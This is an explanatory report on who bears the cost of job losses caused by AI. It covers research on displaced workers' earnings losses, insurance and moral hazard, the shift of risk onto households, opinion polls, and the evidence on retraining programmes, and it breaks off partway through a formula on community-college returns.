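# Who bears the risk of losing work to AI: individual workers or institutions

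## What does a worker lose when a job disappears, and who can carry the loss?

Job displacement is the loss of a job because the work has gone, as when an office closes, a company lays off a large part of its staff, or a machine or computer program takes over the tasks. Workers who quit or are dismissed for misconduct do not count as displaced. The US government has surveyed displaced workers every two years since 1984, and for most of that time displacement was mainly associated with recessions, imports and factory closures. Generative artificial intelligence (AI), software that produces text, code and images on request, has brought it to offices as well. Displaced workers lose wages, have to search for new work and often need retraining. The worker, the employer, or a public or collective fund financed by taxes or contributions can bear these costs, and countries divide them among the three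 very differently.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), in *Worker Displacement*, counted 7.4 million people aged 20 or over in the United States who lost jobs between January 2023 and December 2025 because their plant or company closed or moved, they had too little work to do, or their employer abolished their position or shift. Of these, 3.3 million had held the job for at least three years. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, put US layoffs in 2011 at about 9 million a quarter and thought that many, perhaps most, job losses did the worker little harm. Research on displacement concentrates on the more harmful losses, typically among people who had spent several years with one employer.

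### What the loss consists of

If a 52-year-old who earns $1,000 a week loses the job, searches for 26 weeks, and then takes a job that pays $700 a week, the worker's pay over two years falls by $49,400. The 26 weeks without pay account for $26,000 of that, and earning $300 a week less for the remaining 78 weeks accounts for $23,400. The total is a little under half of the $104,000 that the old job would have paid over the same time.

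The two-year cutoff is arbitrary. The lower wage costs the worker $15,600 a year for as long as the pay gap lasts, and about nine weeks into the third year, the total lost to lower pay exceeds the loss from the time without work.

An experienced worker may accept 30 percent less in a new job because part of a wage often depends on staying in one particular job. Someone who knows a firm's machines, customers and habits is worth more there than anywhere else, and some firms pay all their staff above the going rate. Economists call this firm-specific pay, and workers lose it when they leave. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2020), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, traced the losses of workers in Washington State mainly to a drop in the hourly wage, which recovered slowly. More than half of the wage loss came from the end of a good match between worker and employer. Only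 17 percent came from losing an employer that paid everybody well, and 70 percent of the workers had moved to firms that paid at least as generously as the old one.

Losing a job also has costs beyond lost pay. Reviewing the literature, Davis and von Wachter described more strokes and heart attacks among people who had lost jobs, and worse school results among their children. In Pennsylvania, death rates among mature men who lost stable jobs in the early 1980s rose by as much as 100 percent in the first years. If the higher mortality lasted for life, it would shorten their lives by 1 to 1.5 years. The region was in a very deep slump, and Davis and von Wachter treated it as a very bad case. But researchers have also found higher mortality after job loss in Sweden and Norway, which have universal health care and generous benefits, so replacing income probably does not undo all of the harm.

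### Forty years of US estimates

The modern estimates start with *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, a 1992 working paper by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan that the *American Economic Review* published the following year. The researchers had quarterly earnings from 1974 to 1986 for a 5 percent sample of Pennsylvania's employees, and records on the firms. They compared 9,568 people who left their employers between 1980 and 1986 with 14,028 who stayed, all of whom had been with the same firm since at least 1974. To distinguish layoffs from resignations, they separately examined firms whose employment had fallen more than 30 percent below its late-1970s peak. They defined the loss as the difference, as expected years before the layoff, between what a worker will earn if displaced on a certain date and what the same worker will earn if able to keep the job indefinitely.

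Six years after a mass layoff, the displaced workers still earned 25 percent less than expected, and their earnings recovered little after the third year. The decline had begun about three years before the layoff, as temporary layoffs became more frequent. A study that used only one year of earlier earnings would have understated the loss by nearly half. Factory workers who found a job in the same narrow industry still earned 20 percent less than expected, compared with 38 percent less for those who left manufacturing. Pennsylvania's slump explains only part of the loss. Jacobson and colleagues estimated that a labour market as strong as Philadelphia's would have reduced the average long-term loss by only 30 percent.

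Davis and von Wachter studied job loss across the United States using Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. Their main group was men aged 50 or under, with at least three years in the job, who left firms of 50 or more employees during a mass layoff. They compared these men with similar men who stayed with their employers in that year and the next two. In the first year, earnings fell relative to the comparison group by 39 percent for men displaced in a recession and 25 percent for men displaced in an expansion. Ten to twenty years later, the gap was still 15 to 20 percent after a recession and about 10 percent after an expansion.

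To turn such a path into one number, they added up the yearly losses over 20 years and gave less weight to distant ones:

PDV = Σ (s = 1 to 10) d(s) / (1 + r)^(s − 1) + Σ (s = 11 to 20) d(10) × (1 − λ)^(s − 10) / (1 + r)^(s − 1)

Here PDV is the present discounted value of the loss, d(s) is the average loss in year s, r is an interest rate of 5 percent, and λ is the rate at which the loss fades after the tenth year. The average PDV for 1980 to 2005 was 1.7 years of previous pay. The size of the loss depends heavily on how many other people were out of work at the time.

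| US unemployment rate in the year of displacement | Loss in years of previous pay | Loss as a share of the 20 years' earnings without displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 1.06 | 9.9% |
| 5.0–5.9% | 1.56 | 10.9% |
| 6.0–6.9% | 1.58 | 10.7% |
| 7.0–7.9% | 2.07 | 14.4% |
| 8% or more | 2.82 | 19.8% |

Layoffs of weaker workers, who would have fallen behind anyway, probably explain little of the measured loss. Davis and von Wachter's method compares each man's earnings with his own earlier earnings, which removes any fixed difference in ability. Related work compares all the workers of shrinking firms with all those of stable firms, so that the employer's choice of whom to lay off doesn't affect the result, and finds very similar losses. The choice of comparison group matters more. Adding people who quit or left healthy firms to that group cuts the estimate by about a quarter. In Pennsylvania,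 a comparison with colleagues who kept their jobs at the same troubled firm cut it by about a fifth, because those colleagues lost ground too. Even after a reduction of that size, the loss lasts for decades.

Davis and von Wachter estimate that men displaced between the ages of 51 and 60 lose an average of 1.8 years of pay over ten years, or 24 percent of what they would otherwise have earned. The 52-year-old earning $700 a week would lose more, about 2.8 years of pay by the same ten-year calculation, if the $300 weekly gap never closed. Newer research explains why losses vary so much between workers.

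Fallick, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2024), in *Job Displacement and Earnings Losses*, followed workers aged 25 to 55 from shrinking firms in five states and sorted them by how long they went without work. Of those displaced in 2005, 80 percent had a new employer within two years, and half of this group found one in the quarter they left. These quick movers lost no earnings on average. People who were jobless for a year or more were still over $3,000 a quarter behind six years later. This pattern held among workers from the same firm, in strong and weak local markets, and after allowing for how long each person had been jobless between earlier jobs. Fallick and colleagues therefore lean towards the view that time out of work itself causes the losses, rather than slow job-finders having worse prospects to begin with. They also found that the long-term jobless tend to end up at lower-paying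 firms, which is slightly at odds with the small role that Lachowska and colleagues gave to employers' pay levels.

Nobody can predict which workers will lose the most. In *Adjusters and Casualties*, Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025) found that losses differed widely even among workers of the same age, sex and education who had been displaced from the same firm. Workers with minimal losses had quickly changed industry, occupation and especially region, while those with catastrophic losses eventually made about as many changes, but later.

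In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest survey, from January 2026, 66.1 percent of long-tenured workers displaced in the previous three years had jobs again, including 57.3 percent of those aged 55 to 64. Among people who had moved from one full-time job to another, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from about 62 percent two years earlier. Surveys of this kind tend to show smaller losses than payroll records do because they have no comparison group and rely on workers' memories.

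### Who can carry it

Without an arrangement to share the loss, the worker bears all of it by drawing on savings, relying on a partner's earnings or cutting household spending. The few studies of spending after job loss that Davis and von Wachter reviewed found sizeable cuts, mostly among poorer households.

An employer can carry part of the loss by giving notice, paying severance, or moving people into other work inside the firm. US employers do this unevenly. About 45 percent of the long-tenured workers in the 2026 survey had received written notice, and they were no more likely to have found work than those who had not. Anthropic (2026), which makes the AI model Claude, urges firms that adopt AI to retrain and redeploy staff and to decide beforehand how to use the time the software frees up. A firm under pressure can ignore this advice, which comes from a company that sells the software.

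A public or collective fund pools risk. Many people each pay a small, certain amount so that the few who suffer a large loss do not bear it alone. Suppose 2 in every 100 workers lose their jobs in a given year and each loses $49,400, as in the example. Full compensation would cost each of the 100 workers $988, a little under 2 percent of a $52,000 salary. If 5 in 100 lose their jobs, the cost rises to $2,470. These rates are realistic, since the share of workers displaced in a year rose from 1.9 percent in 1980 to 5.0 percent in 1983 in the group that Davis and von Wachter studied. Job losses, unlike house fires, come in waves, and each loss is larger during a wave. Claims on the fund then rise just as fewer people are paying in. This is one reason governments, which can borrow, usually stand behind unemployment insurance.

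The replacement rate measures a fund's generosity by expressing income after the job loss as a percentage of income before it. A benefit of $500 a week would replace 50 percent of the 52-year-old's income during the 26 weeks of searching, for a total of $13,000. Over the full two years, the benefit and new wages would total $67,600, or 65 percent of the old income. Ordinary unemployment benefits stop when the new job starts, so the worker bears the $23,400 wage gap. Davis and von Wachter noted that even Germany's long-lasting benefits make up only a modest share of what displaced workers lose.

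Funds rarely pay the full loss because people with insurance take less care to avoid or shorten the loss, a problem called moral hazard. If a fund paid the 52-year-old $1,000 a week without limit, taking a job at $700 would mean losing $300 a week. Time limits, partial payment and job-search requirements are meant to reduce this problem, which may be weaker when jobs are scarce. Anthropic, citing studies of the Great Recession and the pandemic, concluded that longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work in those periods.

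Adverse selection is a separate problem that arises before anyone has lost a job. When insurance is voluntary, the people keenest to buy it are those who expect to claim. Premiums rise to cover them, safer customers leave, and premiums rise again. This makes layoffs hard to insure, because workers often see them coming. The Pennsylvania workers had years of warning from falling earnings and temporary layoffs. Compulsory membership solves the problem by keeping safer workers in the pool, which is the main argument for having the state, rather than an insurance company, cover job loss.

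The size of the loss varies by country. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2023) found losses three times as high in Italy, Spain and Portugal as in Denmark and Sweden.

### AI and jobs by late 2026

Companies now name AI as a reason for layoffs quite often. Each month the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US employers announce. Its November count was 75,321, up 71 percent from October (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). Employers attributed 20,992 of these cuts, or 28 percent, to AI, according to a Chinese financial news site's report on the same data (中财网 2026, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*). From January to November they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, about a fifth of all those announced. Earlier in the year, the companies citing AI were mostly technology firms such as Block, Snap and Atlassian.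 In November, consumer-goods makers and insurers joined them; Procter & Gamble plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030.

These are announced cuts, some of them planned for years ahead, and the companies themselves gave the reason (whether anyone can trace a layoff to AI is a separate problem). They are also small compared with ordinary turnover. The 7.4 million displacements in the official survey average about 2.5 million a year, and 142,393 is less than 6 percent of that. Announced cuts of all kinds were 41 percent lower in the first eleven months of 2026 than a year earlier, and unemployment was 4.1 percent in October (Inland News Today, 2026, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*).

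The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month, up to June 2026. The paper ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help to do or take over. It finds no economy-wide displacement. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has grown about 4 percent since November 2022, compared with 6 percent overall. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10 percent in the other three. This age group's employment in the more exposed jobs is now 19 percent below where it would be had it kept pace with the less exposed jobs. A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent. Older workers show no comparable gap.

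Critics objected as soon as the first version appeared in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists attributed the decline to interest rates. In the new version, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations is about 18 percentage points, and controlling for interest rates barely changes it. Education is a stronger alternative explanation. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the gap to about 9 points and leaves it only marginally significant. Either something else is hurting young graduates, or AI is hurting them because it does the kind of work that college teaches, and there is not yet enough data to determine which. Some of the divergence also predates ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

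Evidence from other countries is also mixed. Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible drop in total headcount. A Statistics Canada study, reported by Head Topics in November 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, and youth hiring there had also fallen in jobs with little exposure. In its 2026 paper on AI and employment, the French Treasury (DG Trésor) considers it too early to determine the total effect, partly because firms' use of AI is still modest. In a survey of some 7,000 French companies in early 2026, Genre and Parpais found that firms expect AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

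In the American payroll data, the gap among young workers opened because firms hired fewer of them. Separations, which include both layoffs and resignations, fell in exposed and unexposed jobs alike. A 23-year-old whom no firm hires has lost no job and has no previous wage against which to measure a loss. Unemployment insurance usually requires a work record, and wage insurance tops up pay only for people who earn less after a layoff. The 52-year-old can at least apply for both where they exist. If AI continues to affect employment mainly through hiring, much of the loss will fall on people whom insurance against displacement was never designed to cover.

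## Why are workers told to adapt on their own?

People whose work AI may take over are usually told to learn new skills, and many expect to do it without much help. *Milken-Harris Poll* (Kornbluh and Rodney, 2026) reported that 68 percent of Americans felt they were going through the AI transition entirely alone. In the same study, 64 percent of workers agreed that "If I lose my job to AI, I'll be on my own", according to a conference transcript from the Milken Institute (2026), the think tank behind the poll.

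Workers were told to adapt on their own before AI became a concern. From the late 1970s, governments and employers in many rich countries asked people to prepare for unemployment, illness and old age with less help from shared funds.

### How risk moved to households

Social theorists call this responsibilization, which means making individuals answerable for a risk that institutions used to carry or could carry. Under the criminologist Pat O'Malley's definition, people may have to take over a task that someone else, typically the state, used to do for them, or they may acquire a new duty. *Responsibilisation in Governmentality Literature* (Juhila, Raitakari and Hansen Löfstrand, 2017) traces the idea to the sociologists Nikolas Rose and Peter Miller, and through them to the philosopher Michel Foucault, who studied how governments get people to govern themselves. Both cases apply to AI. Supporting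 people between jobs was already a public duty in most rich countries, while learning to use a chatbot became a duty only when employers began to expect it.

Some of the early work was about crime. David Garland, another criminologist, studied how British officials, unable to bring down crime rates, asked householders, businesses and local groups to do more to prevent crime. Rose (2000) cited Garland and O'Malley among those who saw this shift as patchy and contradictory, with old methods surviving beside new ones.

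Miller and Rose described a move away from social insurance in welfare policy. People could no longer rely on the state when they lost a job or fell ill, and had to plan for these events themselves. Anyone who had not planned could then seem to have caused their own trouble by choosing badly. Governments of the left and the right, from Finland to Australia, adopted these ideas, but they still steered people with advice, conditions and sanctions.

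For the unemployed, the new duty was "employability", the ability to get and keep work. Workers had once relied for security on an employer that kept its staff for decades, but now they were supposed to gain it by learning throughout life and being ready for the next job. Juhila and colleagues cite research at a unit of the Swedish Public Employment Service, where staff expected jobseekers to work on themselves to become more attractive to employers. The Australian government similarly aimed to make disabled people "job ready" rather than to increase the number of jobs. That approach can work while vacancies are plentiful, but if AI reduced the total number of jobs, better-prepared applicants would mostly be competing with one another.

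The political scientist Jacob Hacker measured the change in the United States in the book *The Great Risk Shift* (2006) and a 2007 article, *The New Economic Insecurity*. The share of medium and large firms offering a pension that paid a fixed benefit for life fell from 83 percent in 1980 to less than a third by 2003. Most other firms that still offered a retirement plan had switched to savings accounts, where workers bear the loss if the investments do badly or the money runs out before they die. Over a two-year period, one in three Americans under 65 spent some time without health insurance. The share of workers who lost a job involuntarily over three years was about as high in the early 2000s, when unemployment was low, as in the deep slump of the early 1980s. Hacker also estimated that the chance of an average working-age person's family income falling by half or more rose from just over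 7 percent in 1970 to nearly 17 percent in 2002.

The income figure is the hardest to interpret, because a family's income can halve after a divorce or when a parent chooses to stay at home, as well as after a layoff. The pension figures are better evidence for Hacker's thesis, because employers chose to pass on a risk they had been carrying.

Hacker blamed a "Personal Responsibility Crusade" by corporate leaders and Republican politicians. Talking Points Memo's *The Great Risk Shift That Helped Deliver Donald Trump* described its central idea as the belief that social insurance cost too much and that people with "more skin in the game" would manage risks better. This is the moral hazard argument, applied to pensions and health care as well as job loss. Commentary's *The Politics of Middle Class Anxiety* was more sympathetic, saying that measures such as health savings accounts gave families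 more discretion along with more responsibility. Hacker didn't want to go back to relying on employers either. The 2007 article proposed insurance that follows workers from job to job, including wage insurance for anyone displaced by trade or other changes.

### The AI version

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised to "expand AI literacy and skills development" and to test ways to retrain workers quickly. Hanna, Park and Song (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled By Trump's Plan To 'Upskill' Workers*, noted that this part of the plan differed little from what Democrats, trade unions and technology companies were saying. The American Federation of Teachers, for example, had just announced a $23 million deal with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to set up an academy for AI instruction.

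A task force at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, took up the same theme. Its four leaders are the Republican senator Mike Rounds, the Democratic senator Mark Warner, a co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, and the think tank's president. The task force's *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026) lists three objectives: define the skills that future jobs will need, plan how to "retrain workers for AI-augmented roles", and keep the country's lead in AI while spreading the benefits. None of the objectives includes income for people who lose their jobs.

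Other policy bodies also put skills first. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, calls training the most important way to make AI benefit both productivity and workers, and wants employers, workers and governments to share the responsibility. In *AI Disruption Plan*, Horwitz and Moller (2026) of Third Way, a centrist American think tank, call skills the most powerful defence against disruption. They also propose wage insurance, national minimum unemployment benefits and higher taxes on investment income, because a 56-year-old who retrains may still end up in a job that pays much less.

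When a government offers free courses, it pays for the lessons, but workers still bear the risk that the lessons won't lead to a job. Responsibility can therefore shift onto individual workers ("responsibilization") even when public training budgets are growing.

Executives tend to be blunter. According to a May 2026 Fortune headline, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, warned that workers who resist change would not survive the AI era. Tobi Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff in an April 2025 memo that the company would add questions about AI use to performance reviews, the usual basis for pay and promotion decisions.

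Employers have not always trained workers to use AI. *Employers now have an obligation to build AI skills* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that 42 percent of employees have an employer who expects them to learn AI on their own. In another 2026 survey, reported by CIO Dive, only 36 percent said they had the training and resources to use AI at work, fewer than a year earlier, and employees without four-year degrees were less likely to have had any training. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) reports that 42 percent of British workers said their employer had given no clear guidance on whether to use AI, and 25 percent had taken a course.

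The largest private response so far is Raise Us, a non-profit that Gina Raimondo, the former US commerce secretary, launched in 2026 with about $500 million, much of it from Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. Her partner is Eric Holcomb, a former Republican governor of Indiana. In Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI* (2026), Raimondo said Raise Us would pay for state governments to try out new apprenticeships, tax incentives for firms that retrain staff instead of laying them off, and top-ups for people who take lower-paid work. The $500 million comes to about $68 for each of the 7.4 million people in the latest official displacement survey, but Raimondo presents it as money for experiments and expects governments to pay for whatever works.

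### The case for leaving it to workers

The economist Gary Becker gave the classic account of who pays for training in the 1960s, in work collected in the book *Human Capital*. General training makes a worker more productive at many firms, as learning to use a widely sold AI tool does. Specific training makes a worker more productive only at the firm that provides it, as learning that firm's own machines and procedures does. In a competitive labour market, a firm that trains someone breaks even when

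W(0) = MP(0) − k + G, where G = Σ (t = 1 to n) [MP(t) − W(t)] / (1 + i)^t

W(0) is the wage during training, MP(0) is the value of what the trainee produces in that time, and k is the cost of the training. MP(t) and W(t) are the worker's output and wage in later years, and i is the interest rate. G is today's value of what the firm earns after training by paying the worker less than the worker produces.

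With general training, which is useful at other firms too, rival firms will bid the wage up until it equals the worker's new output. The employer then earns no return on the training, so the worker pays its full cost through a lower wage during training or a course fee.

Suppose a $5,000 course would raise the 52-year-old's output by $40 a week at any firm in the trade. If the employer paid for the course and kept the $40, it could lose the worker to a rival offering $30 more, and if it passed on the $40, it would never get its $5,000 back. A worker who paid would recover the money in 125 weeks, ignoring interest. If the course taught only that employer's own systems, no rival would pay extra for it, so the employer could recover some of the cost by keeping part of the gain. Becker expected workers and firms to share the cost of such specific training, since either side loses its investment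 if the job ends. Some of the firm-specific pay that displaced workers lose is the return on this training.

Becker explains who will pay for training when markets work well. Concluding that workers should pay requires a further premise, that people ought to fund the investments they profit from. Many people would accept that premise for a law degree, but it is harder to apply to someone who needs training only because a computer program now does their old job.

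Workers also know things about themselves that an agency does not, such as whether they could move house, how long they plan to keep working, and whether they could stand two years in a classroom. A 60-year-old may sensibly prefer a lower-paid job now to a long course. In the study by Hanushek and colleagues, the workers who moved quickly lost least, though this doesn't show that the others could have done the same.

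Phil Gramm, a former chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, and Michael Solon of the Hudson Institute object to generous public help on different grounds. In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* (2026), they argue that a new technology brings gains only when workers move from old jobs to new ones, and that aid slows them down. By their figures, about 5.1 million Americans a month have left or lost jobs since 2000, while employers have created slightly more jobs than that. They point to official studies in which workers on Trade Adjustment Assistance went back to work later than comparable workers and earned no more. They also cite a 1988 study in which each extra week of unemployment benefits kept people out of work for up to one extra day. They blame sixty years of growing welfare spending for a fall in labour-force participation among able-bodied people in the poorest fifth,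 from 68 percent in 1967 to 36 percent.

The welfare figures are the least informative about displacement. People who stop working tend to fall into the poorest fifth, so that group will always include many people outside the labour force, most of whom did not recently lose a steady job. The effect of unemployment benefits is better established, though modest. At the upper figure, 13 more weeks of benefits would lengthen a job search by 13 days. The comparison with Trade Adjustment Assistance is harder to interpret, because long courses delay people's return to work by design.

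Gramm and Solon propose a national AI system that would assess unemployed people's aptitudes, train them individually and match them with vacancies, combined with a work requirement. The government would help workers look for jobs, but workers would bear more of the lost income. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November 2026, argues instead that uncertainty about the pace and scale of job losses is no excuse for failing to pass measures that would help workers now.

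### What workers cannot do alone

Becker's model assumes that workers can find the money for training, but many displaced workers can't. Banks lend readily against a house because they can take it if the borrower stops paying, but they have no such security when they lend for a skill. Suppose the 52-year-old turns down the $700-a-week job to study full time for a year. That costs $36,400 in lost wages, plus any fees. If the course closed the whole $300 gap, the worker would earn back the lost wages in about two years and four months, so the course would be a good investment. Without savings, a working partner or a grant, the worker still couldn't pay for it. Raimondo likewise said that most people cannot afford a year without a paycheck and that the country has few ways to earn while learning.

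Job insecurity may also discourage training before anyone loses a job. Crooked Timber's *Jacob Hacker* (2006), a review of Hacker's book, argued that people who think their jobs are risky will spend less on specialised skills, and cited research linking extensive welfare states with highly specialised workforces. Hacker also argued that families need basic financial security before they will take risks on education. If this is right, insurance and retraining support each other, and cutting insurance to encourage retraining could backfire.

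Employers pay for more general training than Becker's model predicts. The OECD reports that more than half of workers who use AI have received employer-funded training. Economists usually explain this by the difficulty of changing jobs, which lets a firm keep trained workers while paying them less than they produce. But when a worker leaves, the next employer benefits from training it didn't pay for, so each firm trains less than would be worthwhile for all of them together. Raimondo calls this a collective action problem, and 88 percent of the business leaders in the Milken-Harris poll agreed that individual companies could not prepare the workforce for AI on their own. The Milken Institute found that a strong majority of leaders personally backed measures to help, but only a small minority of companies had adopted such policies.

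Workers also can't easily find out what to learn. Day reported in *What the Data Say* that 73 percent of employees found it difficult to know what level of AI literacy employers expect. The OECD thinks that fewer than 1 percent of workers will ever need advanced AI skills such as programming, but says it is still unclear exactly which skills the others will need. Zhang and Lee (2025) point out in *Knowledge Workers' Perspectives on AI Training for Responsible AI Use* that many published lists of necessary skills mainly reflect the views of senior managers.

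A worker who guesses wrong can lose a lot of money. If a new version of the software made the skill worthless after 78 weeks, the $40-a-week gain would return only $3,120 of the $5,000 spent on the course. A public fund probably couldn't predict much better which courses will stay useful, but it would pay for thousands of them, so gains from the good ones could cover losses on the bad ones. A worker usually pays for only one or two.

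Hanna and colleagues object that "upskilling" treats AI adoption as inevitable and blames workers harmed by it for not keeping up. Their article rested partly on the claim that AI could not do the work as well as people, which has become much harder to defend since August 2025. Their objection to blaming workers doesn't depend on that claim, because managers choose whether to automate however good the software is. In the King's College London survey of 506 British employers, half said that cutting staff because of AI would be a straightforward business decision or a positive step for efficiency. Among those already using AI, 22 percent had made roles redundant or hired fewer people because of it. Of the employers that reported productivity gains, 14 percent had raised pay or bonuses.

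These figures support asking firms that automate to pay something towards the losses, but they don't show how the payments should work. A worker can lose a job because a competitor adopted AI and took the customers, even though the worker's own employer didn't adopt it and may have no money. Customers also benefit, since 15 percent of the firms with productivity gains had cut prices. A fund that many firms pay into therefore suits the situation better than billing each employer that lays people off.

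### Whom the public holds responsible

The advice to retrain usually combines a moral claim, that workers ought to bear the cost of adapting, with an empirical one, that retraining will restore what they have lost. Either can be true without the other. Even if courses reliably restored earnings, it could be fairer to have them funded by the government, which would recover part of the cost in taxes on higher wages. If courses rarely restored earnings, a worker who paid for one would be worse off, and a free one would leave the $300 gap in place. Measured returns vary so much between programmes that nobody can assume retraining will work.

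Arguing about individual duty may also draw attention away from collective measures. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) argue this about other AI harms in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, citing studies of climate debates in which individual and systemic explanations competed for limited public attention. Nobody has shown that this happens with jobs.

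Opinion surveys are evidence only about the moral claim. In the 2026 Milken-Harris poll, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to start preparing workforce transition programmes now, and workers supported wage insurance, free community college training and notice of layoffs. In April 2026, King's College London asked 2,000 people in the UK who should mainly make sure young people are ready if AI changes the available jobs. Only 9 percent chose young people themselves. Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (January 2026) reported that 67 percent of those surveyed wanted the government to provide job training for AI, and that 86 percent would take part if it were free.

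Workers and executives disagree most about employers' duties. A survey by the consultancy Emergn, described in TechRadar's *Need AI training?*, found that 81 percent of employees thought employers should provide AI training, while 83 percent of chief executives thought employees should train themselves. Investors seem closer to the employees, as 72 percent told Just Capital, a non-profit that rates companies, that firms should fund training. In a poll reported in Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*, 55 percent of respondents agreed that technology companies should be financially responsible for the American jobs AI eliminates. Nearly 60 percent chose help for workers who lose jobs to AI over incentives for companies to keep innovating, as did half of those who had voted for Donald Trump.

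Americans expected help from employers well before ChatGPT. In an autumn 2017 survey by Gallup and Northeastern University, 49 percent of employed Americans said they would look to an employer for training if they lost a job to new technology. Most adults in the survey thought employers should pay for the retraining, according to CIO Dive's *US workers expect employers to pay for retraining after AI job displacement* (2018).

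An older American survey appears to show the opposite. In The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Americans and Lifetime Learning in the Knowledge Age*, 72 percent of respondents said individuals bear "a lot" of responsibility for having the right skills, a larger share than said the same of any institution.

| Who is responsible | King's College London, UK, 2026: chosen among up to two | The Pew Charitable Trusts, US, older: bears "a lot" |
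|---|---|---|
| The individuals themselves | 9% | 72% |
| Schools | 35% | 60% |
| Universities and colleges | 26% | 52% |
| Employers | 12% | 49% |
| Government | 34% | 40% state, 35% federal |
| AI companies | 13% | – |

The two columns come from different questions, so they don't show that people changed their minds. The British question was about young people facing a future that AI had changed, and it allowed only two answers. The American question was about workers in general, and it let people assign a lot of responsibility to everyone on the list, which many did. An American could think that workers should keep their skills up to date, that schools and employers owed them help, and that the government should pay for a course.

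## Does retraining restore what displaced workers lose?

Retraining programmes in the United States raise pay by far too little, on average, to win back most of what displaced workers lose. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs*, in which David Roodman and Maxim Massenkoff combined 56 randomised US studies, puts the average gain at about $1,000 a year for each person offered a place. A 52-year-old whose new job pays $300 a week less than the old one loses $15,600 a year. A few programmes have raised pay by much more, but for small numbers of people, most of them young or on low incomes.

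### Why training is hard to evaluate

Suppose 100 laid-off clerks take a bookkeeping course, 100 others don't, and the trained clerks earn more two years later. The course may be the reason, but the trained clerks might have earned more anyway. People who sign up may be more determined than those who don't, or have savings to live on. Caseworkers may also approve training for the applicants most likely to do well.

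Comparing trainees' earnings before and after a programme introduces a different error. Earnings usually drop shortly before people enrol, because a layoff or a cut in hours leads them to seek training, and part of that drop would have reversed anyway. Economists call this the Ashenfelter dip, after Orley Ashenfelter. Measuring from the bottom of the dip counts the whole recovery as an effect of training. A short follow-up understates the benefit, because it captures mostly the earnings that trainees lose while they study.

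A randomised trial deals with these problems by drawing lots among eligible applicants. If the groups are large, each will contain about as many determined people as the other, and about as many who have just had a bad year, so a later difference in earnings comes from the offer of training. Some people who win the draw never take a course, however, and some who lose it pay for one themselves. To get from the effect of the offer to the effect of the training, researchers divide:

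effect of training = (Y1 − Y0) / (T1 − T0)

Y1 and Y0 are average earnings with and without the offer of training, and T1 and T0 are the shares of each group that trained. Suppose a course raises pay by $3,000 a year, and 50 percent of the people with an offer train, compared with 41 percent of those without one. The gap in average earnings is then 9 percent of $3,000, or $270 a year. Ordinary variation in pay can easily hide a gap that small.

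### Publicly funded training

Those enrolment rates come from Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*, a trial of federal services for low-income adults and displaced workers under the Workforce Investment Act (WIA). Congress replaced that law in 2014 with the similar Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA). Mathematica, a research firm, chose 28 local areas at random and, between late 2011 and early 2013, randomly assigned more than 34,000 jobseekers to three groups. All three could use the job centres' basic services. The second group could also get help from staff, such as skills assessments and one-to-one counselling, and the third could get that help and apply for federally funded training.

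Over 30 months, people who could apply for funded training earned no more than those who could get only staff help. Mathematica called this evidence inconclusive because training enrolment differed by just 9 percentage points between the groups. By the end, the two groups were earning about the same, but the group with access to training had not made up for the pay lost while studying. Only 41 percent of those in that group who trained for a particular occupation found work in it.

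The staff help did better. According to participants' survey answers, it raised earnings by $7,100 over 30 months, or 20 percent, compared with basic services alone. In employers' records the gain was $3,300 over 36 months, or 7 percent, which is probably more reliable because it doesn't depend on memory. Either gain is large for an average of 27 extra minutes with a counsellor. People who got the help also went to more workshops and were more likely to finish a course with a credential, perhaps because counsellors steered them towards courses that offered one.

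Unemployment was around 8 percent at the time, many areas ran out of training money, and about a quarter of the participants had not worked in the previous five years. The results are therefore weak evidence about experienced workers in a better-funded system. *Workforce Development in the United States* (Holzer 2026) reviews other studies that separate the programme's two groups, disadvantaged adults and displaced workers. Two of them matched trainees with similar jobseekers and found that WIA training raised disadvantaged adults' earnings by 11 to 16 percent, while displaced workers gained less or nothing. Holzer notes that displaced workers are often older and coping with a large loss of pay. A course can teach them a skill, but it can't restore a good match with an employer, which Lachowska and colleagues found to be the largest part of such workers' losses.

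Colleges now train far more people than the job centres do. By Holzer's estimate, about 8 million students a year take work-related courses at community colleges and for-profit colleges. In two studies, unemployed people who enrolled at community colleges later earned 7 to 10 percent more than similar people who didn't. Much depends on finishing. Holzer writes the expected gain from enrolling as

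E = P × A + (1 − P) × C

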